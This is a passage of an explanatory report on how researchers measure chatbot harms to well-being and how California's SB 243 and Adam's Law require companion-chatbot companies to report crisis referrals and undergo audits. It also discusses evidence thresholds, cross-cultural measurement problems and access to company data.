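| Human-computer interaction | Something people experience in a particular situation | Studies of users, designing with them | Claimants had stopped checking their online accounts |
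| Science and technology studies | A product of power and public debate | Fieldwork, analysis of how people talk about an issue | The state treated silence as a sign of guilt |

An evaluator from any one of these fields could do careful work and still miss what the others would see.

Researchers can also use the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing. Montag and Elhai (2026), in *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress*, call digital well-being a "blurry concept" and ask researchers to agree on what it means. In psychology, a jingle fallacy means assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy means assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. For example, a team studying "dependence" and a team studying "reliance" may be measuring the same thing without knowing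 it.

### Do the measures work in other cultures?

Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from the UK and the US. *The Technologically Mediated Motherhood Constellation*, a review of how phones and AI affect new mothers, describes a similar bias towards Western, educated, urban people and warns that the results may differ where families are organised differently.

A questionnaire can work well in one country and mislead in another. For example, a scale might treat "I rarely make a big decision on my own" as a sign of low independence. In a place where most adults consult their parents about work and marriage, many confident people would agree with that statement. The average score would suggest a problem even if no one there had ever used a chatbot. ImpactBench, which counts independent decision-making as good for people, could have a related weakness. A chatbot that encouraged a woman to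 decide for herself might pass the test while steering her away from relatives whose advice she wanted.

To check whether a scale works across countries, researchers can ask people in each country what the questions mean to them. They can then test for measurement invariance, which holds when people with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. There is little evidence on whether scales for newer ideas, such as disempowerment or emotional reliance on a chatbot, work the same way across countries. Until there is evidence that they do, ranking countries by their scores would be a mistake, though a randomised trial within one country can still compare two versions of a chatbot.

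### How much evidence is enough?

In 2017 Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide. A coroner's inquest later attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content". *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with her case because scientists still disagree about whether and how digital technologies harm people.

They think the disagreement persists partly because of a cycle, described in the University of Cambridge's account of their paper. Companies spend too little on safety research, so the work falls to independent scientists who lack money and data. As a result, good evidence about what causes harm arrives late, if at all. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety work without causal evidence,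 while also declining to fund the research that could provide it.

Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence". A panel of experts, members of the public or people affected would decide how much evidence is needed before anyone tests a remedy. Researchers could then test safer designs while still investigating the harm. If a company obstructed research or kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence.

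The best-known reply, Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, is sympathetic. It builds on the original proposal for a public list that would rank possible harms higher or lower as evidence came in. Consumer Reports says companies in many industries have cited a "lack of conclusive evidence" to delay regulation. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) took a similar position, saying that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act" because decades of research on child development already offer guidance.

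Other researchers think bad evidence has done as much damage as slow research. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue that flawed studies led people to misunderstand the harms of social media, and that research on AI could repeat the same mistakes. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) complain about "overconfident, unevidenced claims" about technology and mental health in popular books and on Netflix.

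They can point out that the correlations are weak. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Posts about the paper, collected by Altmetric, mention that regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being.

A figure like that is good evidence against a large effect on most teenagers, but it can't rule out severe harm to a few. Suppose that half of all teenagers use a chatbot heavily, and that it causes a severe drop in well-being, of 2 standard deviations, in 1 in 100 of them. The average heavy user's well-being then falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, and heavy use explains about 0.01% of the variation in well-being. Yet among a million teenagers, the chatbot would have badly harmed 5,000. A stronger correlation wouldn't prove harm either, since unhappy teenagers may simply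 be more likely to use chatbots.

Orben has contributed to both sides of this dispute. In *The Need for Nuance in the Tech Use Debate*, an interview with Neri, Orben argued for letting properly conducted science take its course. An article in Future describes Orben's account of recurring panics about technology, in which politicians demand answers, researchers rush, and politicians act on whatever the researchers produce. Orben advised starting to collect data years before the alarm. Like the 2025 proposal, this advice aims to get research started before people are frightened.

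Part of the dispute is about different decisions. The evidence needed to switch off a chatbot's notifications isn't the evidence needed to ban it. If people could put the costs on one scale, the lowest probability of harm that would justify a measure would be:

threshold = cost if the worry is wrong ÷ (cost if the worry is wrong + net benefit if it is right)

Suppose that switching off notifications for teenagers would do 9 units of good if notifications cause compulsive use, and 1 unit of harm if they don't. Switching them off would be worthwhile if the chance that they cause compulsive use is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. A chatbot ban might do 30 units of good if chatbots harm teenagers overall, but 20 units of harm if they mostly help, so its threshold would be 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Bans can do real harm. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on evidence on benefits and harms of social media*,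 Margarita Panayiotou of the University of Manchester warns that banning young people from social media may reduce the support they find there.

The units are invented, and a real panel would have to argue about them. But the calculation shows why a panel shouldn't wait for proof before adopting small, reversible measures or rush into drastic ones. Lowering the threshold for secretive companies makes most sense as an incentive to share data, because secrecy doesn't by itself make a harm more likely. A small measure can also produce the missing evidence. If a company switched off notifications for a random half of its teenage users, researchers could compare the two halves.

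### Who has the data, and who pays?

Such a comparison would need the company's cooperation, as most research on real conversations does. According to Consumer Reports, Molly Russell's father had her phone but waited years for technology companies to give the coroner data about her last months. Chatbots add another difficulty because each user gets different replies, and an outsider may be unable to reproduce what one person saw.

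Governments can require companies to share data. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, according to an analysis by the Oregon Legislature. Senator Chris Coons, who co-leads a bill to open social media platforms to independent researchers, has said he is developing a similar bill for AI companies. The psychologist Prinstein called such legislation essential in *"Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" Questions for the Record* (2025).

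Researchers who take no money from AI companies may still have commitments of their own. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the AI Psychological Research Coalition, the most ambitious attempt so far to organise independent work. Fairplay (2026), which campaigns against marketing to children, announced the coalition's launch in February under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition's other backers include Prinstein's university, the Human Change Foundation and the Center for Humane Technology, where Khan has called for an independent field of research.

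The Coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 19 and 20 October 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and that participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
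- emotions and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- knowledge and information
- the development of children and adolescents

They also agreed to share research infrastructure, coordinate funding and keep a literature review up to date. Shared definitions and data would help with the problem Montag and Elhai describe. But the Coalition's list is itself a taxonomy, and the objections of Berman and colleagues apply to it. It concentrates on what happens in people's minds and relationships, and has no heading for cases where software denies someone a benefit or a job. It also has no separate heading for positive effects, such as a lonely person feeling better.

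The Coalition's literature review calls the project "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". At the conference, one of the partners declared a "public health emergency" before the research on the new agenda had begun. Neither fact makes the Coalition's findings wrong, just as company funding doesn't make a company's findings wrong. In both cases, researchers can reassure readers by publishing their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, and by committing to publish whatever they find.

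Specialists as well as campaigners have called for more research. SmarterArticles reports that more than 30 specialists at a workshop for the World Health Organization recommended in March 2026 that impact assessments of AI systems include mental health and that researchers track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.

### What California will make companies report

California decided it had enough evidence to pass two laws on companion chatbots, although its Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged in an analysis of one chatbot bill that the full effects on children are unknown. Both laws define companion chatbots by what they can do, so they probably also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

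The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report must state how many times the company referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the company's procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing its chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users, and it may contain nothing else.

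A count of referrals is a weak measure of harm, and it could make a worse product look safer. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one detects 900 of them while the other detects 300. If each chatbot refers every user it detects once, the second will report a third as many referrals even though it misses 700 people in danger. The count also leaves out how many people use the product, how many referrals went to the same person and whether anyone called the number they were given.

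The law requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. An earlier version would have required regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final version doesn't.

Adam's Law (SB 1119), which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, brought back audits. Its sponsors named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the act replaces the parts of SB 243 that dealt specifically with children. It does not change the reporting duty, because it amends a different section (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

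Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children can use, a company must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. Independent auditors will check whether the company complies with the law. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says companies must also set up a way to report incidents, which the attorney general will oversee. Industry groups objected to the burden, and one complained that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

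This comes closer to the accountability forum that Metcalf and colleagues wanted, since prosecutors and the families of harmed children can sue companies that break the law. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without finding out how any child fared. The final law also makes less public than earlier versions of the bill, which would have sent every audit to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them from 2028 (CalMatters, 2026). Now the attorney general can obtain an audit only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Parents will be able to read a company's safety policy and its number of crisis referrals, but they will see the audit only if the company publishes it.
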